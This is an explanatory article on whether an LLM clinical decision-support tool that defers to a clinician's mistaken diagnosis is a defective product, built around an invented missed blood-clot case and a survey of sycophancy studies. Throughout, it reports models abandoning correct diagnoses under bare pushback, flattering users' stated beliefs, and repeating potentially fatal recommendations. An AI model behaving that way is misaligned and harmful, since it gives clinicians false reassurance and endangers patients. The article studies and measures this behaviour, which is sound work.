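# Can a decision-support tool that agrees with its user be a defective product?

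## The question, and a case to test it on

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. It ranges from alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly to conversational tools that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Unlike the alerts, the conversational tools sometimes give a correct answer and then drop it once the clinician states a wrong one. Researchers call this sycophancy, or, more neutrally, deference. A patient harmed as a result may want to sue the company that designed and sold the tool, arguing that this behaviour makes it a defective product. A regulator may want to make such companies test for the behaviour before any patient is harmed. Case law offers little guidance so far. *Artificial Intelligence in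 Health* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, surveys lawsuits over health-related AI. Most were at an early stage that August, and none had reached a finding on the merits.

### The calf-pain case

In this invented case, a woman of fifty comes to an ordinary outpatient appointment with pain in her left calf. The doctor thinks she has strained a muscle and types the findings into a CDS tool that runs on a language model: her age, a sore and slightly swollen calf, a run the previous weekend, and a nine-hour flight the week before. The tool lists deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg, first among the possible causes and suggests an ultrasound scan. The doctor replies that this is surely a strain, but gives no new finding or argument. The tool then agrees that a strain is the most likely explanation and doesn't mention the scan. The doctor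 sends the patient home to rest. Five days later, part of the clot breaks off and travels to her lungs. She survives with permanent injuries. The clot was already there at the appointment, and a scan that day would have shown it.

The medicine in this case is ordinary. CDC's *About Venous Thromboembolism (Blood Clots)* warns that doctors often miss clots in both the leg and the lungs. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Venous Thromboembolism* lists swelling, pain, cramping and aching among the symptoms, and a pulled muscle could cause any of them. Lewis (2020), in *Patient with rheumatoid arthritis with deep vein thrombosis*, describes a fit young man who left a minor injuries unit with a diagnosis of calf strain. An emergency department found the clot by ultrasound later the same day.

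Delay is common, too. In *Delayed Venous Thromboembolism Diagnosis and Mortality Risk*, Kang, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) studied 3,525 adults in two US health systems who had reported possible clot symptoms in primary care and were diagnosed with a clot within the next 30 days. For about four in five, the diagnosis came more than 24 hours after the visit. When clinicians reviewed a sample of the records, they most often traced the delay to the practitioner, who had typically attributed the symptoms to a condition the patient already had. In the larger system, 8.3% of patients with a late diagnosis died within 30 days of it, compared with 2.5% of the others. The smaller system had too few deaths to show a difference. The researchers acknowledge that some of the clots may have formed after the visit, so not all the delays were necessarily doctors' mistakes.

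### From fixed alerts to conversation

Early decision support used if-then rules. *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* gives drug-interaction flags, allergy checks and limits on antibiotic prescribing as examples. If the chart lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders penicillin, an alert appears. The doctor can override the alert, and often does, but disagreeing with the rule doesn't change its output, because the doctor's opinion is not one of its inputs. These systems warn too often rather than agree too readily, because an alert appears whenever its condition is met, even if it is irrelevant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* attributes "alert fatigue" to this design, meaning that clinicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Later systems used machine learning to predict events such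 as sepsis from patient data.

A language model takes everything the doctor types as input, including what the doctor believes. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed a user's stated opinion through the models' internal processing. The opinion entered early and then biased the retrieval of the answer. A small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, transmitted it. When the researchers disabled those heads, the models agreed with users' errors much less often and kept most of their factual accuracy, which suggests that the deference is at least partly separable from the knowledge. The tool is still meant to respond to some of what the user types. If a doctor adds that the ultrasound came back clear, for example, the answer should change.

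The usual explanation for deference is training on human approval. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a scoring model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that even light training of this kind increases agreement with false beliefs if, among the answers the model already tends to give, the agreeing ones score higher on average than the correcting ones. Researchers now dispute whether people's preferences are to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgments and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and that the preference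 was often strongest where the user was right. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. On average the models were about as sycophantic before the preference stage as at the end, having learned sycophancy from raw text and from example conversations that developers chose. Larger commercial models may differ. The dispute probably matters less for a lawsuit than for engineering, since developers choose the example conversations and also choose to train on approval.

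Clinicians already use such tools on a large scale. OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less able to spot a bad answer. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis.

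In the calf-pain case, it matters whether the doctor forms a view before consulting the tool. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with general-practice trainees in Germany, who typically formed their own view first and then used a language model as a cross-check. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A doctor who works like that will naturally tell the tool what they think.

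### Regulators and lawsuits

Two bodies of law are relevant to the tool. The first is regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, including some software, and reviews many of them before they go on sale. But Congress has excluded decision support that meets certain criteria from the legal definition of a device. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and apparently none that used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A doctor who consults a language model today is therefore very likely using something the FDA has never reviewed.

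FDA review does not compensate anyone. To be compensated, the patient has to sue under tort law, the rules on remedies for wrongful harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges built much of it case by case, so the same facts can lead to different outcomes in different states. Federal law also sometimes displaces a state-law claim.

The most familiar tort is negligence, or carelessness that causes harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what the injured person must prove: the defendant owed her a duty, the defendant breached it, she suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible, which usually means that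 the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A surgeons' white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, defines the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. A patient suing the doctor in the calf-pain case would therefore try to show that a competent outpatient doctor would have ordered the scan for someone with a swollen calf and a recent long flight.

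Strict product liability focuses on the product rather than the defendant's conduct. The leading case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, which the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) recounts. A man was using a power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him in the forehead. The lower court had found no negligence by the manufacturer. The Supreme Court of California held the manufacturer liable anyway, reasoning that whoever puts a defective article on the market should bear the cost of the injuries it causes. A patient who sues on this theory does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. With software, she may first have to persuade the court that it is a "product".

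Lawyers sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its own design. In one of the Congressional Research Service's examples, a child burned himself with a child-resistant lighter that was missing its safety latch. The calf-pain case fits this category badly, since the fault is not in one bad copy of the software.

A design defect is a fault in the whole product line. In *Young v. Pollock Engineering Group*, a worker was loading a machine when a colleague accidentally switched it on, and it badly injured his hand. His employer later fitted a guard. An appeals court allowed the design claim against the machine's manufacturer to go forward, even though a person's mistake had triggered the accident. Design defect is the most natural category for a tool that abandons correct answers under pressure, and the patient would argue that the maker could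 have built one that kept them.

A warning defect is a failure to warn users effectively, or at all, about a danger. The maker of a smoke detector faced such a claim after a fatal fire because it had put its advice on where not to install the device in small, tight print in a seven-page pamphlet. The equivalent here would be a missing or hard-to-find notice that the tool may change its assessment to match the user's.

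Many courts hold makers strictly liable only for manufacturing defects, and judge design and warning claims by something close to a negligence standard.

### Who could be sued

The doctor is the obvious defendant. The patient can usually also sue a hospital or clinic that employs the doctor, because an employer is liable for torts its staff commit in the course of their work. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* says both are likely to be sued when a physician negligently uses a flawed AI recommendation, and reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision.

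The maker of the tool is the third candidate. Often, however, the maker has built the tool on another company's language model, and the deference may have come from that model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot and an underage user, a federal district court allowed product claims against Google as a component manufacturer because Google's language model allegedly underlay the chatbot. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ruling concerned whether such claims may proceed, so it does not establish that Google was liable, but it leaves the developer of the underlying model as a possible candidate.

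### Why the case is awkward

Most writing on liability for medical AI starts from software that misleads a clinician. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes a physician who suspects an abnormality on a scan, sees that the AI has found none, and withdraws a correct finding to agree with it. The surgeons' white paper considers whether a surgeon was negligent to follow a flawed recommendation or to ignore a superior one. In the calf-pain case, the doctor ignored the tool's good advice and, within about a minute, followed its bad advice, which repeated the doctor's own opinion.

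*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* explains that the FDA's exemption for decision support similarly assumes a clinician who can examine the basis for a recommendation and weigh it against their own judgment. In this case, the error began with the clinician's judgment.

A lawyer for the maker would stress that the right diagnosis was on the screen, that a trained professional read it and rejected it, and that the tool changed its answer only because the doctor told it something false. This argument has some force, particularly on causation, because a doctor that sure of a strain might have sent the patient home whatever the second reply contained.

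The patient's lawyer can reasonably reply that people seek a second opinion because the first may be wrong, so a company that sells a diagnostic cross-check can expect doctors to bring mistaken diagnoses to it. Catching them is a large part of the product's purpose. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in sixteen Kenyan clinics using a language-model tool, physician reviewers judged that risk in the clinician's initial notes had been fully mitigated in 8% of visits. The tool also made harmful recommendations about as often, and clinicians kept more than half of those in the final record. A tool that echoes a doctor's mistaken diagnosis fails to catch the error and gives the doctor false reassurance.

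In *Ford Motor Co. v. Bartholomew*, a jury found against Ford because its transmission design would lull a prudent driver into a "false sense of security". The transmission could appear to be in "Park" without having fully engaged, and the car rolled backwards and injured its driver. The analogy to a decision-support tool is imperfect because that driver had no correct reading in front of her to reject. It also assumes that the tool's second reply was a malfunction. A manufacturer could answer that the tool was properly giving weight to the judgment of the only party who had examined the leg.

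## What it means for a tool to defer

A tool defers when the user's stated belief or wish changes and the tool's assessment moves towards it, although the facts of the case are the same and no new fact or argument justifies the move. Whether the tool in the calf-pain case malfunctioned therefore depends on the doctor's second message. The tool was right to change its answer if the message gave a reason to think a clot less likely, but it deferred if the message gave only an opinion.

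"Assessment" includes the leading diagnosis, how confident the answer sounds, which alternatives it mentions, which findings it stresses and what it recommends doing next. In the calf-pain case, the tool changed the order of the diagnoses and stopped recommending the scan. If it had changed only the order, the patient might still have had her scan.

Researchers define sycophancy in slightly different ways. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) counts a medical answer as sycophantic only when it shifts towards a user's false claim. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift towards it, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", which includes checking the user's premises, expressing the right amount of doubt and mentioning relevant alternatives. An answer can fall short in these ways without containing a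 false statement. The broader definition suits a diagnostic tool better, because nobody yet knows who is right when the tool answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) similarly judges changes of answer in general by the support available at the time, not by how things turned out. A tool that drops a wrong diagnosis merely because the doctor insists on the right one has therefore also deferred, even though its final answer is correct.

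The definition leaves out motive. Shapira and colleagues told four commercial models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief distorted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, so they found little sign of the attempt to please that the word "sycophancy" suggests.

### How much a bare opinion is worth

The manufacturer's defence, that the tool was right to give weight to the only person who had examined the leg, has some merit. The doctor may have noticed something and not entered it into the tool, so even an opinion given without reasons is weak evidence about the patient. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much such an opinion should change the tool's estimate.

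Suppose, with invented figures, that the typed findings alone make a clot 30% likely. Suppose also that doctors say they are sure of a strain in 85% of patients who have one and in 40% of patients who have a clot. The odds of a clot start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 40/85 lowers them to about 0.20, a probability of 17%. The doctor's confidence nearly halves the chance of a clot, but 17% is still far too high to stop mentioning a scan. A tool that gave the doctor's opinion the proper weight would have reported a lower chance of a clot and kept its recommendation.

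Nobody knows these figures in a real conversation, and Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging whether a change was warranted. They leave open how much weight a user's claimed expertise deserves, which they think depends on the system's role and the stakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work that defines sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than rational inference allows.

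Deference is easier to judge in a test than in practice. The person who writes a test case decides the facts, and the imaginary doctor in it has examined nobody, so the doctor's opinion carries no information. A maker could object that the tool can't distinguish a test from a clinic, so it gives the opinion the weight it would deserve in a clinic. That seems to excuse some loss of confidence, but it doesn't excuse dropping the scan. In a clinic, the tool could also ask the doctor which finding points to a strain.

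### What deference is not

Agreement alone doesn't show that a tool deferred to its user. If the tool would have ranked a strain first given only the facts, it didn't defer to the doctor, even if both are wrong. To check this, someone has to run the case with a neutral prompt, a question that gives the facts without revealing what the user believes or hopes.

Changing an answer for a good reason, such as a clear ultrasound, is not deference either. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, varying the claim's source. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was just the user's belief, which is roughly the right order of priority.

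The models that defer less also learn less. In a version of the experiment where half the added claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. The researchers then switched off 1,000 of the billions of internal weights in two small open models, choosing them only for their part in deference. Deference fell and general ability hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Deference looks like an excess of a useful tendency, which makes it harder to remove without losing the useful part.

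A tool that misses a clot when given only the facts of the case is inaccurate, and its maker needs to improve its medical knowledge or reasoning. A tool that defers can already find the clot from those facts, but it changes its answer to agree with the doctor.

Invented content, often called hallucination, is also distinct from deference. A tool can report a blood test nobody ordered, even if the user did nothing to prompt it. The two faults can occur together. Ping and colleagues describe an exchange in which the user supported a false claim with a fake citation. The model deferred by accepting the claim, then invented an author and a study method for the fake article.

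Automation bias runs in the opposite direction from deference, in which the tool's answer follows the person's view. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared. Deference can lead to automation bias when a doctor mistakes the tool's repetition of their own hunch for independent confirmation. The doctor in the calf-pain case showed no automation bias toward the first answer, which they rejected, but may have shown some toward the second.

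### The preference-sensitivity test

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, a 2026 post prompted by a lawsuit over ChatGPT's legal advice, proposes a test for what it calls preference sensitivity. The tester gives the system the same facts and neutral task twice, such as assessing a lawyer's letter. The user hints in only one run that she hopes the letter is wrong. The tester then compares the conclusions, confidence, authorities cited, treatment of law that goes against the user, and recommended action.

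Then the tester changes a fact that should matter, such as whether the user ever signed the release in dispute, and checks how the answer changes. The tester repeats the test over many trials and over whole conversations, because a system can pass on one question and drift as the exchange gets longer. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* reports that a legal model ranked second-safest on a standard robustness test but held up on fewer than 7% of items under repeated pressure. It lost most of its correct answers to ordinary disagreement, before anyone claimed to be a lawyer.

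Stanford Law School treats disagreeing by default as a defect equal to agreeing by reflex, and it scores a refusal to engage as an answer. Comparing four imaginary tools on variations of the calf-pain case shows why. In the table, the contrarian tool opposes whatever the doctor believes, and the rigid tool never changes its first answer.

| What the doctor adds to the findings | Independent tool | Deferring tool | Contrarian tool | Rigid tool |
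|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clot first, scan advised | Clot first, scan advised | Clot first, scan advised | Clot first, scan advised |
| "Surely a strain" | Clot first, scan advised | Strain first, no scan | Clot first, scan advised | Clot first, scan advised |
| "Surely a clot" | Clot first, scan advised | Clot first, scan advised | Strain first, no scan | Clot first, scan advised |
| Today's ultrasound showed no clot | Strain first | Strain first | Strain first | Clot first, scan advised |

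If a tester tried only the doctor's wrong opinion, the contrarian tool and the rigid tool would both pass. But the contrarian tool would talk a doctor out of a correct suspicion, and its answer depends on the doctor's belief just as much as the deferring tool's does. The rigid tool would send patients for scans they had already had. This matters in practice because an engineer can lower a deference score by making a model rigid. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to go along with users, they also followed reliable sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated.

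Most of the test applies directly to medicine. The conclusion becomes the leading diagnosis, the authorities become guidelines and studies, and the adverse law becomes the findings that count against the doctor's view. The fact that should matter could be a clear ultrasound or the absence of a long flight.

The post's rule that the legal conclusion a user wants should never change the answer needs some adjusting for medicine. A doctor usually believes a diagnosis rather than hoping for it, and that belief can be weak evidence, so the tester should write cases in which the doctor has no evidence for the belief. Patients' wishes are also legitimate grounds for some medical advice. If a patient refuses injections, the recommended treatment should change, though the diagnosis should not. A medical tester therefore has to treat the patient's preferences about treatment as facts of the case and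 vary only the clinician's view. Medicine is easier to test in one way, because a scan can often settle whether there was a clot, while two competent lawyers may go on disagreeing about a letter.

### Putting a number on it

Suppose a tester has 400 written cases with known diagnoses, and the tool gets 320 right under a neutral prompt. The tester runs those 320 again with a wrong opinion added to each, and 48 answers turn wrong. The deference rate is 48 out of 320, or 15%. The other 80 cases are left out because the tool's first answer was already wrong. In their tests of longer conversations, Ping and colleagues also keep only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct.

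Some of the 48 might have turned wrong anyway, because language models choose their words partly at random. To estimate this retest noise, the tester repeats the neutral prompt with no opinion added. If 16 of the 320 turn wrong, the noise is 5%. Subtracting that from the 15% that turned wrong with the opinion leaves a net effect of 10 percentage points, or 32 cases. Because this compares only the two rates, the tester can't tell which 32 answers the opinion changed.

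Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, applied a strict version of this control to eleven models. They replayed each conversation with the user's pushback deleted and every other character unchanged. One model, Anthropic's haiku-4.5, still changed up to 26% of its answers in some conditions, so the noise is not always small.

Repetition also matters because a model that caves one time in five will usually keep its answer, so a tester who looked only at its single most likely answer would record no caving. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) sampled twenty answers per question for this reason.

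The wording of the opinion can change the result as much as the choice of model. Gupta and colleagues found that naming a specific wrong answer, rather than just objecting, raised the share of answers that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 points. Huang and Zhang compared users who asserted the opposite verdict with users who merely disputed the answer, and found that the models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini moved by 38.1 points under a fairly confident contrary opinion and by 4.7 under a hedged challenge. Huang and Zhang used moral dilemmas rather than medical cases, so the sizes may not carry over. Still, "this is surely a strain" and "are you sure?" are evidently different tests, and a deference rate means little unless the tester also reports the wording. *SyPS* (2026) also tests requests for reassurance and expressions of distress,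 scoring each separately against a neutral prompt.

The deference rate also misses partial shifts, because it counts only whether an answer turns wrong. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures these shifts by estimating how strongly the user's message and the model's answer each support a claim, then calculating how far the answer moves with the user's stance. A score of 0 means that the answer ignores the user's stance, and a score of 20 means that it moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance does. A measure like this would detect the change if a tool still listed the clot first but now called it "unlikely".

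### Why accuracy hides the fault

A hospital comparing tools would probably look first at accuracy, and a tool that defers to its user can score well on that measure. Suppose clinicians are right 85% of the time and an independent tool is right 80% of the time. A tool that repeated the clinician's diagnosis would score 85% and look like the better product, but it would add no information, because it would be wrong whenever the clinician was.

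Among 1,000 patients, these clinicians misdiagnose 150. The echo catches none of those errors. If the independent tool's mistakes are unrelated to the clinicians', it correctly diagnoses 80% of those 150 patients, catching 120 errors. It also wrongly contradicts the clinicians in 170 of the 850 cases they got right. Checking at least 290 disagreements would be a real burden, but it would give the clinicians a chance to correct the 120 errors. In practice, clinicians and tools tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so the tool would probably catch fewer.

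If the tool instead defers to the clinician in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, it catches 60 of the clinician's errors instead of 120. But it also drops 85 of the 170 wrong answers it gave when the clinician was right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%. Anyone who tests the tool on ordinary records that include the clinician's working diagnosis could see this as an improvement. To measure the fault, the tester has to deliberately give the tool wrong opinions and count the answers that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right.

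### Hard cases

An order set is a ready-made bundle of tests and treatments for a common situation, such as admission to intensive care. The FDA's examples of software that supports a clinician's decision include evidence-based order sets tailored to "clinician preference". Such tailoring usually isn't deference. If two blood thinners suit a patient equally well and the software lists the doctor's usual one first, its assessment of the patient hasn't changed. The software would be deferring if it left the ultrasound out of a leg-pain order set because the doctor thinks most sore calves are strains, since a belief about patients would then have removed a test that the facts warrant.

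One-sided requests are harder. If a doctor asks for the findings that support a diagnosis of strain, a list of those findings is a correct answer, and the doctor knows it is one-sided. Botas and colleagues see nothing wrong with writing talking points for one side of a debate about school uniforms. They contrast this with a doctor who asserts that the symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report to justify discharge. They would want the model to question that premise, which it can do while still writing the report.

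Botas and colleagues tested 18 models on 349 claims about the world, and every model followed the user's stance more closely when given a task than when asked a question. On their scale, Claude Fable 5 rose from 1 to 19 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 28 to 70. The researchers counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user. If the doctor in the calf-pain case had typed "write a discharge note for a calf strain", the tool might have written one without mentioning a possible clot. To tell whether that was deference, we would need to see whether the tool mentions a clot when given the same findings and a neutral request for a note.

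When the facts are ambiguous, a tool may split evenly between two diagnoses under a neutral prompt. Siding with a doctor who has seen the patient is then sensible, but the tool should still report the doubt. If it becomes nearly certain after a bare opinion, it has deferred in its confidence, even if the diagnosis turns out to be right. Models also defer most on ambiguous questions, which doctors presumably bring to a tool more often than clear ones. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on questions where they were unanimous.

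The definition is hardest to apply to record summaries, because a summary may offer no diagnosis at all. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan raised the problem in a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2024, as Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) reported. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, they asked ChatGPT-4 to summarise a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, and the summaries differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. In another example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the summary added "fever", which was not in the report and could tip a reader towards pneumonia.

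This was a small demonstration on a model that is now several generations old. Identical prompts on identical documents also produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different history, so a single pair of summaries can't show how much of the difference came from the stated suspicion. The conceptual point has held up better, which is that a slanted summary can pass an accuracy check because every sentence in it can be true.

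When a doctor asks for the history relevant to a possible heart attack, the summary should be selective and put the heart findings first. It defers to the doctor if it omits something any reader would need because of the suspected diagnosis. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* gives examples of what a fluent summary may omit: an allergy, a previous treatment that failed, or a relevant negative finding. A tester could have physicians list such items for each record in advance, then request several summaries for each suspected diagnosis and several with none stated, and count how often the listed items are missing.

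## How often medical models give way

Many researchers who test medical models for deference simulate a patient who objects, because people now ask chatbots about their symptoms. The user in the calf-pain case is a doctor, whose opinion about a diagnosis deserves more weight than a patient's, so deference rates measured with simulated patients may not apply to decision-support tools.

### When a patient objects

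Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 cases taken from licensing-exam questions and published case reports. A language model played the patient. It described the symptoms, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three more messages without reporting any new symptoms. The researchers varied how wrong the diagnosis was, using a close alternative to the right answer, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome".

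When the patient insisted on the close alternative, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. The two commercial models did better, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models differed more on the invented disease, which Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, adopted half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

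Models often dropped their diagnosis without adopting the patient's. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the close-alternative conversations, mostly to a third disease. When a control patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed 65.0% of the time on average, more often than with most of the patients who named one. A neutral follow-up question from another control patient changed far fewer diagnoses in most models, but GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned about a fifth of the diagnoses it had rated most confident, so some of its changes reflect instability rather than deference.

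Loss of accuracy is a better guide to deference than these percentages, which include cases that a model got wrong from the start. On the exam questions, the close alternative lowered the models' accuracy by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points, and the two commercial models lost about 12 points each.

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 research questions with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". A simulated user then pushed back in four messages, starting with mild confusion and ending with open scepticism about AI. They measured Resistance, the share of cases in which the model has not yet abandoned its first answer after a given message. On the diagnostic cases, GPT-5's Resistance fell from 93.0% after the first message to 83.3% after the fourth, while Claude Sonnet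 4.5's fell from 44.1% to 16.1%.

On the yes-no-maybe questions, no model kept even half of its answers to the end. Kim and colleagues conclude that all the models yield more easily on clear questions than on ambiguous cases, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite in their results. Their conclusion also seems to conflict with Huang and Zhang's finding that a contrary opinion sways a model most when its own answers are divided. The format may explain much of the difference between the clear questions and the ambiguous cases, because a move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as giving way, while a new diagnosis counted only if it contradicted the original one.

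More worryingly, the OpenAI models in this study abandoned 88% to 98% of their correct answers to the research questions but only 68% to 87% of their wrong ones. The format may partly explain this too. The models tended to settle on "maybe" and stay there, and a noncommittal answer is hard to argue with. If most of those "maybe" answers were wrong, they would lower the share of wrong answers that the models abandoned.

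A patient's fear can also put pressure on a model. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 67 real patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, for whom a hospital's specialists had already recommended either treatment or observation. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro received each case in four versions: a clinician's summary, the patient's own neutral account, that account with a line of anxiety about having treatment, and that account with a line of anxiety about going without it. The researchers ran each version five times on each model, for 4,020 runs in all.

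When a model gave a definite recommendation in both versions compared, the two recommendations matched in 78% to 97% of cases. Anxiety moved ten recommendations towards the specialists' choice and eighteen away from it, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The clearest effect was in Claude, which replaced a recommendation to treat with a noncommittal answer in ten cases when the patient feared treatment, and never did the reverse. Some of these changes may be appropriate, as may other adjustments to a patient's wishes about treatment.

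### When a clinician objects

Ping and colleagues attributed the same false claims to laypeople, nurses, medical students and physicians, which allows a direct comparison. They put 500 consumer-health questions to five open models in 1.2 million trials. When challenged after a correct answer, the models gave in to laypeople 5.1% of the time, to nurses 5.8%, to students 8.2% and to physicians 9.0%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% to 14.1%. These rates are low compared with those in the patient studies, probably because the user objected only once and most questions were about settled facts about a named disease.

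Models also gave in more often when the false claim followed their own answer (7.0% of the time) than when it was part of the original question (2.5%). Once a model had answered, a user who cited fake sources was on average less persuasive than one who cited nothing. The models' written reasoning suggests why, since they spent more of it checking the user's claim when it challenged an answer they had already given. The doctor in the calf-pain case contradicted an answer already on the screen and offered no support, the combination of conditions under which these models gave way most.

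*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that most closely resembles a doctor consulting a diagnostic tool. The researchers tested eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all, on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version received each case first by itself, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition the clinician was an expert, and in another the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis.

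The misguided clinician lowered the share of answers that listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions and ranged from zero in Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points in GPT-4o. The expert raised the share by 20.4 points, partly because the models repeated the expert's list. Clinicians rated how much harm the misguided next steps could do. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its twenty runs.

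In a second experiment, the model committed to one diagnosis and the clinician then argued for another. Some clinicians gave reasons that fitted the case, and others simply asserted a plausible wrong diagnosis, as the doctor in the calf-pain case did. When the clinician gave no reasons, GPT-5 without extra reasoning dropped 16.5% of its correct diagnoses, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped 44.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 73.9%. When the clinician gave reasons, GPT-5 dropped more, at 45.7%, but both Claude models dropped fewer. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though they did not test this.

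A user's seniority, as well as their argument, can affect how often a model gives way. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three models that they were clinical decision support systems and gave them 308 exam-style questions with five options each. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong answer suggested by a medical student 5.6% of the time, and 14.9% of the time when the same answer came from a specialist. Without any opinion, the model gets 19.2% of the questions wrong, so it would choose any given wrong option about 5% of the time anyway. The student had almost no influence, while the specialist roughly tripled the rate. When the specialist gave the right answer, the model's accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points.

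Claiming medical authority did not always make a user more persuasive. When a user repeated the same objection to GPT-4o ten times, "I disagree with your diagnosis" overturned 22.7% of correct answers at some point, compared with 9.7% when the user claimed to be a physician. The changes that followed plain disagreement usually didn't last.

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, found much larger effects with models current in March 2026. They wrote 200 dental radiology cases in Turkish, half with images, and gave them to five chatbots. The chatbots were right 58.8% of the time with a neutral prompt, but only 35.5% of the time when told that a specialist had found the case consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. ChatGPT-5.3 switched to the specialist's diagnosis in about 52% of the cases it had got right under the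 neutral prompt.

That figure is a deference rate in the sense used here, but it probably overstates the fault. When a model is wrong four times in ten, some deference to a specialist is reasonable. The researchers also asked each question only once per condition, so they could not subtract answer changes that would have happened on a retest anyway. It is harder to excuse that, after the specialist's opinion, the models reported about the same confidence in wrong answers as in right ones, so a doctor could not have used it to spot the errors.

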